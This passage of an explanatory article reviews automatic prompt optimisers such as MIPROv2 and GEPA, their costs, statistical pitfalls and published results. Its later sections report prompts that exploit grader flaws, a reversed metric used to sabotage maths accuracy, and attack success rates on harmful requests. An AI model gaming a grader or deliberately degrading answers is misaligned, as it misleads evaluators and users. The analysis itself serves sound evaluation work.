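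Each trial runs the chosen combination on a random mini-batch, a small sample of the examples. At regular intervals, MIPRO also runs the combinations with the best average so far on the full set. At the end, it returns the combination with the best score on the full set. If 40 trials use 25 examples each, and every tenth trial is followed by one full test on 200 examples, the search takes 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 runs instead of two million. Mini-batch scores are noisy, but the surrogate combines evidence from many of them, and a combination that scored well by luck must still do well on the full set to be returned.

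Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also considered simpler ways to assign credit. One was to change a single step at a time. This makes it clear which change affected the score, but it is slow, and a better answer prompt may have no visible effect until the query prompt improves. In early experiments it worked no better than the alternatives. Another was to extend OPRO by giving each prompt its own list of past instructions, each with the score of the whole program. A good answer instruction would then score low whenever it ran with a bad query instruction. The surrogate handles this better because it can compare trials that pair the same answer instruction with different query instructions.

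The surrogate's main limitation is that it can only choose from a fixed list. If none of the ten query instructions tells the model to look up the city instead of the person, no combination will include that advice, however many trials the search runs.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps writing new instructions throughout the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues developed it to learn more from each run than a single score (*GEPA*, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026). Like ProTeGi and TextGrad, it has a model read failures and rewrite the prompt, but it also uses the program's full traces and any text that the scoring code produces.

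Scoring code often produces useful text and then discards it. A software test, for instance, may generate a detailed error message but return only a score of 0. A GEPA metric can return both. For the Marie Curie question, it could return 0 and the comment "All three passages were about radioactivity. The page on Warsaw was missing." This comment suggests that the query prompt probably caused the failure.

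The search starts with a pool containing only the original program, and each round has six steps:

1. Choose a candidate program from the pool.
2. Choose one of its prompts to edit. By default GEPA takes them in turn, so it might edit the query prompt in one round and the answer prompt in the next.
3. Run the program on a small batch of training examples, three by default in DSPy, and collect the traces, scores and comments.
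4. Show the current instruction and this evidence to the reflection model, which is GEPA's proposer model, and ask it for a new instruction.
5. Run the edited program on the same batch, and discard the edit unless the score rises.
6. Run a successful edit on every validation example, record its score on each, and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

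GEPA's standard prompt asks the reflection model to find niche facts about the task and put them in the instruction, according to the DSPy developers' guide to GEPA's advanced features. The resulting prompts can be long and specific. For one program that searched twice, Agrawal and colleagues started with an instruction that only named the input and output fields. GEPA replaced it with a detailed guide to writing the second query. If the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model was to search for the region (the prompt's example was the Madeira archipelago).

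This is more specific than the general advice that Melcer and colleagues found in most of their prompts written from feedback. Such details help if new questions resemble the training questions, but otherwise they may be useless or misleading.

A batch of three examples is a weak test of an edit. If an edit makes no real difference, and both versions have an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the edited version will still score higher on three questions about 34% of the time. The validation examples are a better test, and GEPA will not return a lucky edit unless it also has the best average on them. But the edit does join the pool, and GEPA may use part of its budget trying to improve it.

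### How GEPA chooses which program to edit

GEPA uses each program's score on individual validation examples to keep a more varied set of programs than it would by following the best average. Always editing the program with the best average is simpler, but Agrawal and colleagues found that this can leave a search stuck, repeatedly failing to improve one early success.

Suppose there are three candidates and four validation items, with a score of 1 for a correct answer:

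| Candidate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| P2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| P3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

GEPA first lists the candidates with the best score on each item. P1 and P2 tie on items 1 and 2, P1 leads on item 3, and P3 leads on item 4. GEPA then removes any dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every item and beats on at least one. P1 dominates P2 because it matches P2 on items 1, 2 and 4 and beats it on item 3. Neither P1 nor P2 dominates P3, because only P3 gets item 4 right.

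P2 is therefore eliminated, even though its average is twice that of P3. A beam search that kept the two programs with the best averages would have kept P2 and dropped P3, the only program that could answer item 4.

GEPA then picks either P1 or P3 at random as the next program to edit, with probabilities proportional to the number of items each one leads on. P1 leads on three and P3 on one, so P1 has a 75% chance of being picked. If the search ended now, GEPA would return P1, which has the highest average.

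Keeping P3 is useful if its prompts contain a helpful instruction that P1's lack, such as one in the query prompt to search for places instead of people. A later edit could keep that instruction and fix P3's other failures. GEPA can also merge two candidates by taking the query prompt from one and the answer prompt from the other, which makes sense when different lines of edits have improved different prompts. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* gives a default limit of five merges per search.

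A drawback of this variety is that P3 may have answered item 4 correctly by luck. With hundreds of validation items, some weak programs will probably qualify this way. Even so, when Agrawal and colleagues compared policies on four tasks with one small model, GEPA's did better on average than always editing the best program or keeping the best four.

The remaining candidates form a Pareto front whose objectives are the individual examples, not accuracy and safety. All four columns in the table use the same metric, and if that metric checks only for correct answers, a program that also helps with every harmful request is not penalised. When a task has several objectives, the metric combines them into one score for each example, and GEPA returns the program with the best average. The front therefore prevents a "bland compromise" only in a limited sense, although that is why Future AGI's *DSPy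 Optimizers Explained in 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells tools for AI developers, recommends GEPA for such tasks. A search whose front has accuracy on one axis and refusal on the other needs a different set-up.

### Choosing an optimiser

The choice of optimiser depends partly on the amount of data. DSPy's developers suggest BootstrapFewShot for around ten examples, its random-search version for 50 or more, and MIPROv2 for 200 or more if the user can also run at least 40 trials. With fewer examples, MIPROv2 can easily pick a combination of instructions and demonstrations that scores well on them only by chance.

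GEPA depends more on the quality of the feedback. If the metric returns only a number, the reflection model gets a sentence such as "This trajectory got a score of 0" along with the trace. DSPy's guide to choosing an optimiser, *Optimizers*, warns that MIPROv2 or a simpler instruction optimiser may then do better on the same budget. GEPA is a better choice when the metric can also return an explanation of failures, such as a list of the documents that a search missed.

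| Optimiser | What it changes | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Demonstrations | About ten examples and a reliable pass-or-fail metric | Can keep runs that reached the right answer by bad steps |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and demonstrations | About 200 examples and a numerical score | Chooses from a fixed list of candidates |
| GEPA | Instructions | A metric that explains failures, and a strong reflection model | Loses much of its advantage without useful feedback |

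The kind of failure matters too, because demonstrations are useful for showing a format or style, while instructions are better for rules with conditions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues generally got the best results from optimising both, but Agrawal and colleagues, who used newer models, did better with GEPA's instructions alone. Demonstrations also make prompts longer and, according to DSPy's guide, tend to fit the training set too closely.

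The cost of a DSPy optimisation run is hard to predict. DSPy's developers estimate that a typical simple run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes, but they warn in their guide to choosing an optimiser that MIPROv2 or GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls. The cost depends on the models, the length of the prompts and the number of examples.

For GEPA, a developer can set a limit directly or choose a light, medium or heavy preset. DSPy's published code shows how it calculates the limit. For a program with two prompts and 100 validation examples, the medium preset allows

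100 + 60 + 980 + 600 = 1,740

scoring calls. The four terms cover an initial full test, an allowance for generating candidates, 28 mini-batches of 35, and six more full tests. These terms only set the size of the budget, and the search does not have to follow that schedule. In GEPA's actual loop, testing an edit on a batch of three takes six runs, three before the edit and three after. An edit that passes then takes another 100 runs on the validation set.

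Validation therefore uses most of the budget, and a smaller validation set allows more edits. For GEPA, DSPy's developers recommend the smallest validation set that still represents the real task, with as many examples as possible in the training set. For prompt optimisers in general, DSPy's overview of optimisation instead suggests using 20% of the data for training and 80% for validation. The advice probably differs because each of GEPA's training examples is a possible source of a new lesson. However, a very small validation set makes it more likely that the winning prompt scored well by luck. If the developer provides no validation set, GEPA uses the training set for both purposes and logs a warning about overfitting.

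Calls to the reflection model add to the cost of a run. *GEPA in depth* estimates that a medium run on this kind of program makes roughly 12 to 36 of them. The reflection model is usually stronger and more expensive than the model running the program, so these few calls can cost more than all the scoring.

Results also depend on the version of DSPy. According to Future AGI, version 3.4.1, released on 12 October 2026, changed GEPA's default method for writing instructions. The reflection model now receives traces as structured data instead of one long piece of text. The same search with the same random seed can therefore give a different result than in version 3.4.0, so a developer who upgrades should measure the starting program again before comparing scores. Some details in the documentation are also out of date. For example, *GEPA in depth* describes a default reflection model, but the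 published code stops with an error unless the developer supplies either a reflection model or a custom method for proposing instructions.

For a new program, it makes sense to start with BootstrapFewShot, which costs little to run, and to try the other optimisers only if the resulting program scores too low on separate examples. Future AGI gives much the same advice.

### What the metric rewards

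The metric is ordinary code, so a developer can change it to make any of these optimisers work towards a different goal. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it rewarded wrong answers to competition maths problems. The search had to keep the task description intact but could add irrelevant text. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

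A safety check can go in the same place. The following metric for GEPA expects a refusal when a training example carries the label "harmful", and a correct answer otherwise:

```python
def safe_and_correct(example, pred, trace=None,
                     pred_name=None, pred_trace=None):
    if example.harmful:
        passed = is_refusal(pred.answer)
        comment = "Refused correctly." if passed else "Helped with a harmful request."
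    else:
        passed = same_answer(example, pred)
        comment = f"Expected {example.answer}; the program gave {pred.answer}."
    return dspy.Prediction(score=float(passed), feedback=comment)
```

The developer has to supply `is_refusal`, which could be a call to a judge. The training and validation sets also need harmful requests, because otherwise the first branch never runs and the metric measures only accuracy.

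The three optimisers would use this check differently. Given a version of the check that returns only pass or fail, BootstrapFewShot could turn a successful refusal into a demonstration. But it uses only four successful runs by default, and if the first four are ordinary questions, the prompt will contain no refusal from the program's own runs. MIPROv2 would use the check only through its effect on the average score. GEPA's reflection model would receive the feedback "Helped with a harmful request" and could write an instruction to prevent it. GEPA would also keep the only program that refused a particular jailbreak, although it might still return a less safe program with a better average.

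DSPy's main examples do not include a check like this. The original paper compiles its search program with exact match, which tests whether the answer is the same as the reference. DSPy's built-in version, *answer exact match*, ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, so "The Eiffel Tower" matches "Eiffel Tower". The current MIPROv2 examples use exact match for an agent that searches Wikipedia and SemanticF1 for longer answers. SemanticF1 uses a model to judge how well the content of an answer agrees with the reference. The GEPA examples on DSPy's home page use a semantic F1 score and accuracy.

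One exception is PUPA, a task in the GEPA experiments that scores response quality and how well the program protects private information. DSPy's reference page for GEPA also lists safety as a possible part of a score, along with correctness, speed and cost. The release notes for DSPy 3.1.0 mention a tutorial on using GEPA to optimise a trusted monitor, a model that checks another model's work for signs of harmful behaviour. But a developer who copies one of the standard question-answering examples gets a metric that measures only how well the answer matches the reference answer.

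## Checking whether accuracy has improved

A prompt search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so the winner would usually appear to beat the starting prompt even if every candidate were equally good.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose a search writes 20 prompts, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests each one on 50 questions. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true accuracy by chance, is

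√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. Any one prompt has only a 4% chance of getting 41 or more questions right. But if the 20 scores are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one prompt does. On average, the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected top score is

70 + 1.87 × 6.5 ≈ 82%

The 12-point gain is entirely luck, and the winning prompt will score about 70% on new questions. Testing each prompt on 500 questions would cut the standard error to about 2 points and the expected top score to about 74%.

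In practice the effect is smaller, because a search normally tests all its candidates on the same questions. Some questions are easy or hard for every prompt, so the scores rise and fall together. Picking the highest scorer favours only the luck that the prompts don't share. If the correlation between any two prompts' scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, which brings the expected top score down to about 76%. Candidates are also often rewordings of one another, which makes their scores more alike.

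Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated the size of this effect in real searches. One search used SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model and accepts an edit only if the validation score rises. As in the example above, there were 20 candidates and 50 validation questions, here competition maths problems answered by DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each problem, they took the difference in score between the selected prompt and the starting prompt, then shifted these differences so that they averaged zero. They flipped the signs at random to simulate 20 candidates with no real advantage, and kept the best. Over 20,000 repeats, the median gain from luck alone was 6.2 points, about half of what independent scores would give. The actual search had reported a gain of 6.0 points, but the gain on 250 new problems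 was 0.4 points.

They also give a quick formula, in which the expected excess is √(2 ln k) standard errors for k candidates. For 20 candidates this gives 2.45 instead of 1.87, which would put the top score in the first example at 86%. The formula is useful as a rough warning, but it overstates the bias when there are few candidates.

### What a fair comparison needs

A separate test set removes this bias, but only the first time it is used. A developer who sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the search and tests again is then using the test set for selection.

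The developer should test the starting prompt and the winner on the same questions and compare the results question by question. Giummarra and colleagues did this for GEPA with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 250 maths problems. The model solved 204 problems with both prompts, 21 with neither, 22 with only GEPA's prompt and 3 with only the starting prompt. Only the 25 problems where the results differed can show which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 25 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur about once in 6,400 tries. The gain of 7.6 points is therefore very unlikely to be luck. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems would give much weaker evidence, with a chance of about one in 80.

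A good test result for one prompt doesn't show that the search would work again. Searches involve random choices, which are fixed by a number called a seed, so a fair test of a method repeats the search with several seeds. Yang and Li (2026) report an extreme case in *Compile as Hypothesis*. Their search altered listed components of a prompt, such as its role, constraints and examples. One version began by applying rules based on a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. On a financial analysis task, the unoptimised prompt scored 0.67 out of 1. Five seeds of this version gave two scores near 0.57 and three between 0.13 and 0.14, so a developer who ran only one seed could have seen either a modest loss or a severe one.

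The test date can matter too, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on the spacecraft rules. Yang and Li scored the same 931-character prompt on graduate-level science questions and got about 0.87 and 0.89 in two tests, then 0.65 within 48 hours. They also found that a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, had answered some requests with an unidentified fallback model during an outage. To guard against such changes, they compared prompts on the same day and checked the model name in every response.

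### The original results

The papers that introduced the main methods reported gains on models that are now old and compared the optimised prompts with several different baselines.

Zhou and colleagues tested APE with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on 24 small language tasks such as forming plurals and finding synonyms. Secondary sources disagree on whether APE matched or beat human-written instructions on 19 of these tasks or on all 24. The figure of 19 comes from one version of the paper, and the figure of 24 comes from a revised version. In the version with 19, which uses averages over five runs, people consistently did better on two of the tasks. APE's average advantage in that version was small. It scored 0.765 and people scored 0.749, after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models,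 APE did at least as well as the default human prompt on 17.

APE also found a longer version of "Let's think step by step" that raised InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%. But the longer version did worse than the original phrase on Google's PaLM 2-L, scoring 58.8% against 71.8% when Yang and colleagues tested it for the OPRO paper.

OPRO's best instruction for PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. With no instruction the model scored 34.0%, so the gain is either 8 or 46 points depending on the baseline. Surprisingly, the best instruction from GPT-4 reached only 74.5%, so the choice of proposer model mattered too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, Yang and colleagues reported improvements of up to 50% over human-written prompts, but that figure is for the most favourable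 task.

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models, and ran MIPROv2 on the same programs. The tasks included answering questions that need several searches, solving competition maths problems, following precise instructions and protecting privacy.

| Optimiser | Task model | Tasks | Baseline | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | InstructGPT | GSM8K | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| OPRO | PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 71.8 | 80.2 |
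| MIPROv2 | Qwen3 8B | Average of six | 45.2 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B | Average of six | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| MIPROv2 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Average of six | 53.0 | 58.7 |
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | Average of six | 53.0 | 65.2 |

The baseline for APE and OPRO is "Let's think step by step", and for the other two it is the unoptimised program.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make successful outputs more likely. GRPO used 24,000 runs of each program and raised the average score for Qwen3 8B to 48.9, while GEPA used about 3,900 runs on average and reached 54.9. GEPA did better on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of 30 competition maths problems called AIME-2025, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. The comparison tested GRPO only at 24,000 runs, and it might do better with more runs or different settings.

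The averages cover tasks with very different gains. With GPT-4.1 Mini, more than two fifths of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The choice of baseline also affects one of the paper's headline results, a 12-point advantage over MIPROv2 on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B. MIPROv2 lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 20%, while GEPA raised it to 32%. GEPA's gain over the starting program was therefore less than 5 points, or between one and two problems out of 30.

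Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, tested DSPy's optimisers on five practical tasks and got similarly uneven results. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 64.0% at judging whether prompts met a criterion, and from 85% to 90% at routing requests to the right agent. Large gains often reflect a poor starting prompt. When GPT-4o mini had to decide whether code contained errors, MIPROv2 raised its accuracy from 37.3% to 74.0%, but random guessing would have scored 50%, and a more careful handwritten prompt reached 64% without optimisation.

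### Tests on newer models

In 2026, several groups compared optimised and unoptimised prompts on newer models, and their results were much less favourable. Yang and Li reported in November that most searches produced no significant gain on strong reasoning models. They tested four kinds of search: their own component search, a variant that uses the model's profile to choose changes, GEPA, and ESPO, which proposes rewrites and checks them by resampling before adopting one. On the financial task with Qwen3.8-flash, GEPA changed the score by 0.002. Repeated tests of the same prompt on the same day varied by about 0.007, so GEPA's change is not evidence of improvement.

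These null results are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the experiments used only 5 examples for development, 8 for validation and 20 for testing. On 20 right-or-wrong questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points. Yang and Li gave partial credit, which reduces the variation, but their margin of 0.007 covers only repeated runs on the same 20 items, and another 20 might give a different result. Eight validation examples are also too few to choose a prompt reliably, so a larger search might have found an improvement that theirs missed.

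The larger tests support the same conclusion for some kinds of task. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA tried 28 revisions and accepted none. On a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, every method got two or three of 30 questions right, and a second round with 100 questions also showed no significant difference. GEPA had written chemistry and physics advice into the prompt, but this advice did not help with new questions.

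Yang and Li explain the pattern by dividing failures into three kinds. A model may lack the knowledge a question requires, run out of output tokens before it finishes, or give an answer in a form the grader cannot accept. They argue that a better prompt can fix formatting errors but cannot supply missing knowledge or more output tokens. To test the second kind of failure, they limited answers to 150 tokens. The score fell to 0.15, and no prompt search improved it.

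Giummarra and colleagues provide clearer evidence that formatting matters, but their results don't fully separate the effect of format from that of running out of output tokens. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt on two models, with 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 maths problems held back for testing. GEPA raised accuracy on the maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. They examined the 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with GEPA's prompt. In six cases the original answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as "106" where the grader expected a degree sign. In the other 12, the model had used all 4,096 output tokens without giving a final answer. With GEPA's prompt, which included an instruction to output only the answer, it finished within the limit.

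A prompt can therefore fix some cut-off answers if a shorter answer fits within the token limit. None of the 18 cases showed the new prompt correcting faulty reasoning, although nobody could check the hidden reasoning in the 12 unfinished answers. The new prompt still helps users who need a complete answer within a token limit, but the result is little evidence about whether the model became better at maths.

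On HotpotQA, neither optimiser improved on a one-line prompt. GEPA returned the starting prompt for Qwen and a slightly worse one for DeepSeek, while SkillOpt lowered the test scores of both models. Qwen's validation score rose by 15.6 points with SkillOpt, but its test score fell by 3.2. For DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted an edit that added an instruction to include qualifying phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The edit gained 0.8 points on the validation set but lost 6.2 on the test set, where the reference answers were usually shorter.

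The original GEPA experiment, in which HotpotQA was the greatest success, used a different version of the task, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Agrawal and colleagues' program had to search for the relevant pages, so a better query prompt could find facts that the model would otherwise never see. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that already contained the answer. Their one-line prompt scored about 82 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, which left much less room for prompt optimisation to improve the result.

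*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It covers 141 optimisation runs with six optimisers and eight models, with three seeds for almost every combination. The models had to solve chess puzzles given as text, 559 for optimisation and another 559 for testing. Chess suits this purpose because a program can score each answer exactly and with little computation, and new games constantly supply new puzzles.

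Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser, produced the largest gain, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 7.6 points, from 26.3% to 33.9%. The other three models' significant gains were at most about 2 points, or around 11 puzzles. Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons, but they found 14 significant results, and chance alone should produce only about two. Some searches reduced accuracy. With BootstrapFewShot, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 31.7% to 23.2%, and MIPROv2 scored below the starting prompt more often than above it.

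Lesort and colleagues also checked whether better puzzle-solving led to better chess. They had three of the improved models play up to ten moves from various openings against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average quality of the moves did not improve significantly. A prompt can raise accuracy on a test set without much benefit for the wider task the test represents.

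### Which edits help, and which models benefit

Total scores do not show which changes to a prompt were useful. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed about 20,000 pairs of successive prompts from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA searches. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2. For each type of edit, they compared the change in accuracy between pairs with that edit and pairs without it. They weighted the comparisons to adjust for differences between the earlier prompts, such as length and room for improvement.

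On maths tasks, adding general directives such as "make sure to" was associated with a change in accuracy 10.3 points worse than without them. On logic tasks, requests to be brief or simple were associated with results 8.3 points worse. On tasks that require a sequence of operations, instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points, and irrelevant or repetitive material with a loss of 6.0. These four associations remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

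These results do not prove that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because the previous prompt was already failing, and it often changes several things at once. The maths result also depends heavily on one set of problems. The models already got about 97% of the maths questions right on average, so an edit could lower accuracy far more than it could raise it. In Giummarra and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, GEPA's winning maths prompts contained many instructions about format and completion. Such instructions can help a model that is failing to produce a usable answer, but may distract one that is not.

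Models also differ in how much they gain, which can change which one looks best. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models from 2024 on eight datasets, before and after using TextGrad to optimise a separate prompt for each model. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on half the pairs of models, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.23, which means the rankings agreed on about six of the ten pairs. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place after optimisation.

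Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat their searches, so some of these changes may come from small random differences between closely matched models. The chess results support the general point more firmly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started more than 5 points behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 but finished ahead of both on average over three seeds. A developer choosing a model for one job has good reason to optimise the prompt for each candidate before comparing them.

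A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. Lesort and colleagues tested prompts from one model on a different model in 49 combinations, and accuracy rose in 31 and fell in 16. The prompt that had helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite most lowered accuracy in five of seven other models. After changing models, a developer should therefore test the old optimised prompt against a plain one.

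### Prompts that exploit the grader

A fresh test set protects against lucky scores, but not against a prompt that exploits a flaw in the grading. If the same grader marks both sets, the flaw will raise both scores. In APE's rhyming task, repeating the word counted as a rhyme, and four of the five leading instructions told the model to repeat the word. Zhou and colleagues discovered this when they added examples of real rhymes to the prompt. The examples conflicted with the instruction, and accuracy fell sharply.

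Yang and Li found a modern version of this in the one experiment where GEPA did well. On the financial task with GPT-6, GEPA raised the score from 0.704 to 0.844. They also give the final score as 0.891 in one place, but their stated gain of 0.14 matches the lower figure. The grader scored answers on several criteria, and GEPA's reflection model received feedback on the ones each answer failed. The model inferred part of the grading rubric from this feedback and added it to the prompt. The new text required one of two summary formats, specified exact field names and included a warning that violations would score zero.

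When Yang and Li removed that block of text, the score fell to 0.809. They concluded that rebuilding the rubric accounted for about 0.035 of the gain, and that the other 0.105 came from better instructions, such as the correct order for financial calculations. The split is uncertain because it comes from one search and a small test set. Other instructions may also have been fitted to the grader, and removing one block doesn't measure their effect. ESPO, which has a stricter rule for accepting changes, adopted no new prompt on the same task.

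The detailed feedback that makes GEPA effective can also help it exploit the grader. A comment such as "the summary used the wrong template" helps the reflection model fix a real error, but it also reveals how the grader works. Hiding the comments would make exploitation harder but wouldn't prevent it, because APE found the rhyming trick using only scores. *PrefPO* (2026), by Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, optimises prompts using pairwise preferences instead of scores. This leaves no numerical score to inflate, but a prompt may still win by appealing to the judge's tastes.

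Learning the grader's rules can be useful. An instruction to use a particular format improves the system if another program needs that format to read the answer, but if the format matters only to the benchmark, the instruction raises the score without helping any user. To tell the difference, a developer can read the winning prompt, remove suspicious passages and test it again. The developer can also mark the final answers with a second grader that the search never used, or have a person check the answers that changed from wrong to right.

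### When a gain is likely

Prompt optimisation is most promising for tasks that the model can already do but often fails to answer in the required form. Typical causes are unstated conventions, overlong answers and vague instructions for intermediate steps, such as writing a search query. Reading 20 or so wrong answers before optimising is a quick way to check. If most contain the right result in an unusable form, a better prompt will probably help. If the model does not know the relevant facts, a search tool or a stronger model would help more.

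The task must also leave room for improvement. In Yang and Li's tests, Qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 problems from two years of the AIME competition, so no prompt could raise its score. A weak starting prompt leaves more room but does not guarantee a gain. In a pilot experiment on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues started from a carefully written prompt, and GEPA returned it unchanged after almost ten hours. They switched to a one-line prompt to give the optimisers more room to improve it, but still saw no improvement.

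Clear feedback may also matter. A maths problem has one correct answer, and if the format is wrong, the rule for next time is obvious. On HotpotQA, a reasonable answer can lose marks for having a few more words than the reference, and a rule based on that loss may be wrong for the next question. This would explain why GEPA helped with maths and not with HotpotQA, but the two tests also differed in budget and other settings.

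The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models gain less from prompt optimisation. On the same task, Yang and Li found almost nothing to gain with Qwen3.8-flash but a large improvement with GPT-6. In the chess experiments, the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, and two of the strongest did not improve significantly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which began just behind those two strong models, improved most. The effect of adding demonstrations is also unpredictable. The method whose added demonstrations lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by more than 8 points raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's by 6.

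A search can produce a worse prompt, so one precaution is to keep the starting prompt unless the new one is clearly better. Yang and Li tested a rule that chose the simplest prompt whenever validation scores were nearly equal. It made the best choice in five of seven cases and avoided both collapsed prompts. But in a larger trial of 77 cases, taking the prompt with the highest validation score won 47 times, compared with 37 for the cautious rule. The cautious rule often went back to the starting prompt when the optimised one was better.

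## Checking what an accuracy search does to rules and attacks it does not score

A developer who confirms that an optimised prompt is more accurate still does not know what else the new wording changed. The search may have expanded the prompt from one line to several hundred words, but it measured only their effect on the accuracy score.

### Three expectations

One might expect an accuracy search to erode rules it does not score, because it keeps any edit that raises the score, whatever else the edit does. Suppose a model declines 3% of ordinary questions because it is too cautious. An instruction to always give a final answer would recover some of the lost accuracy, but it might also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, which the search never tests.

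It is also reasonable to expect no effect. Models learn to refuse mainly in training, and a prompt search does not change the weights. Many of the edits it selects change the answer format or add general advice, such as to reason in steps, and have no obvious connection with safety.

Optimising a prompt for accuracy might also improve safety, since a clearer prompt could help the model follow all its instructions, including the safety ones. The proposer model may even add cautious wording that nobody asked for. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect when TextGrad was run on directly harmful requests, with a helpfulness rating as the score. The attack success rate (ASR) began at 7% and never exceeded 5% in the following steps, because the optimiser rewrote the prompt to prioritise safety as soon as it processed the harmful requests. But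 an ordinary accuracy search contains no such requests, and the ASR rose when other scores were used.

A score can rise even when part of what it measures gets worse. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to optimise a prompt for spotting fabricated citations. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fabricated citations caught and the share of genuine ones passed. It rose from 70.2% to 76.1%. False alarms fell by more than half, but the share of fabrications caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%, so the optimised prompt missed nearly twice as many. A developer who cared mostly about catching fabrications would have been better off with the original prompt.

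### Written rules outside the score

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on prompts that contained explicit rules. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs. The task model was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the proposer model was Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used HotpotQA, the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a length limit. Each optimiser ran three times on each task.

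For the two question-answering tasks, the starting prompt told the model to:

- reply with a single JSON object (a text format that programs can read) and nothing else
- answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the passage did not contain enough information
- keep the answer to 20 words or fewer
- cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs, on HotpotQA only.

The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt, but they received a score only for correct answers. Every question in the search had an answer, so "UNANSWERABLE" could never earn a point. Han and Kim then added unanswerable questions to the test sets and checked every output against every rule with ordinary code rather than a human or model judge.

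Their main measure was net regression. If, out of 100 questions, a new prompt breaks a rule on 15 where the old prompt obeyed it and obeys it on 5 where the old prompt broke it, net regression is 10 points. They ran the unchanged starting prompt twice to see how much results varied by chance, and new violations never exceeded 0.7%.

At first the results looked like strong evidence that accuracy search erodes rules it does not score. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 21 to 34 points, while net regression on the citation rule reached 10.7 points for TextGrad, 22.3 for GEPA and 41.6 for MIPROv2. The model also seemed much less likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable. It correctly answered "UNANSWERABLE" on 89.3% of such questions with the starting prompt, but on only 22.2% with MIPROv2's prompts.

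Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the different rules rose and fell together, which suggested a common cause. They had limited each answer to 200 output tokens. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and it often reached the limit first. Under a rule fixed in advance, the checking code counted any reply without a readable object as breaking every rule about content. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 (98.4%) were replies that had been cut off before the model cited anything.

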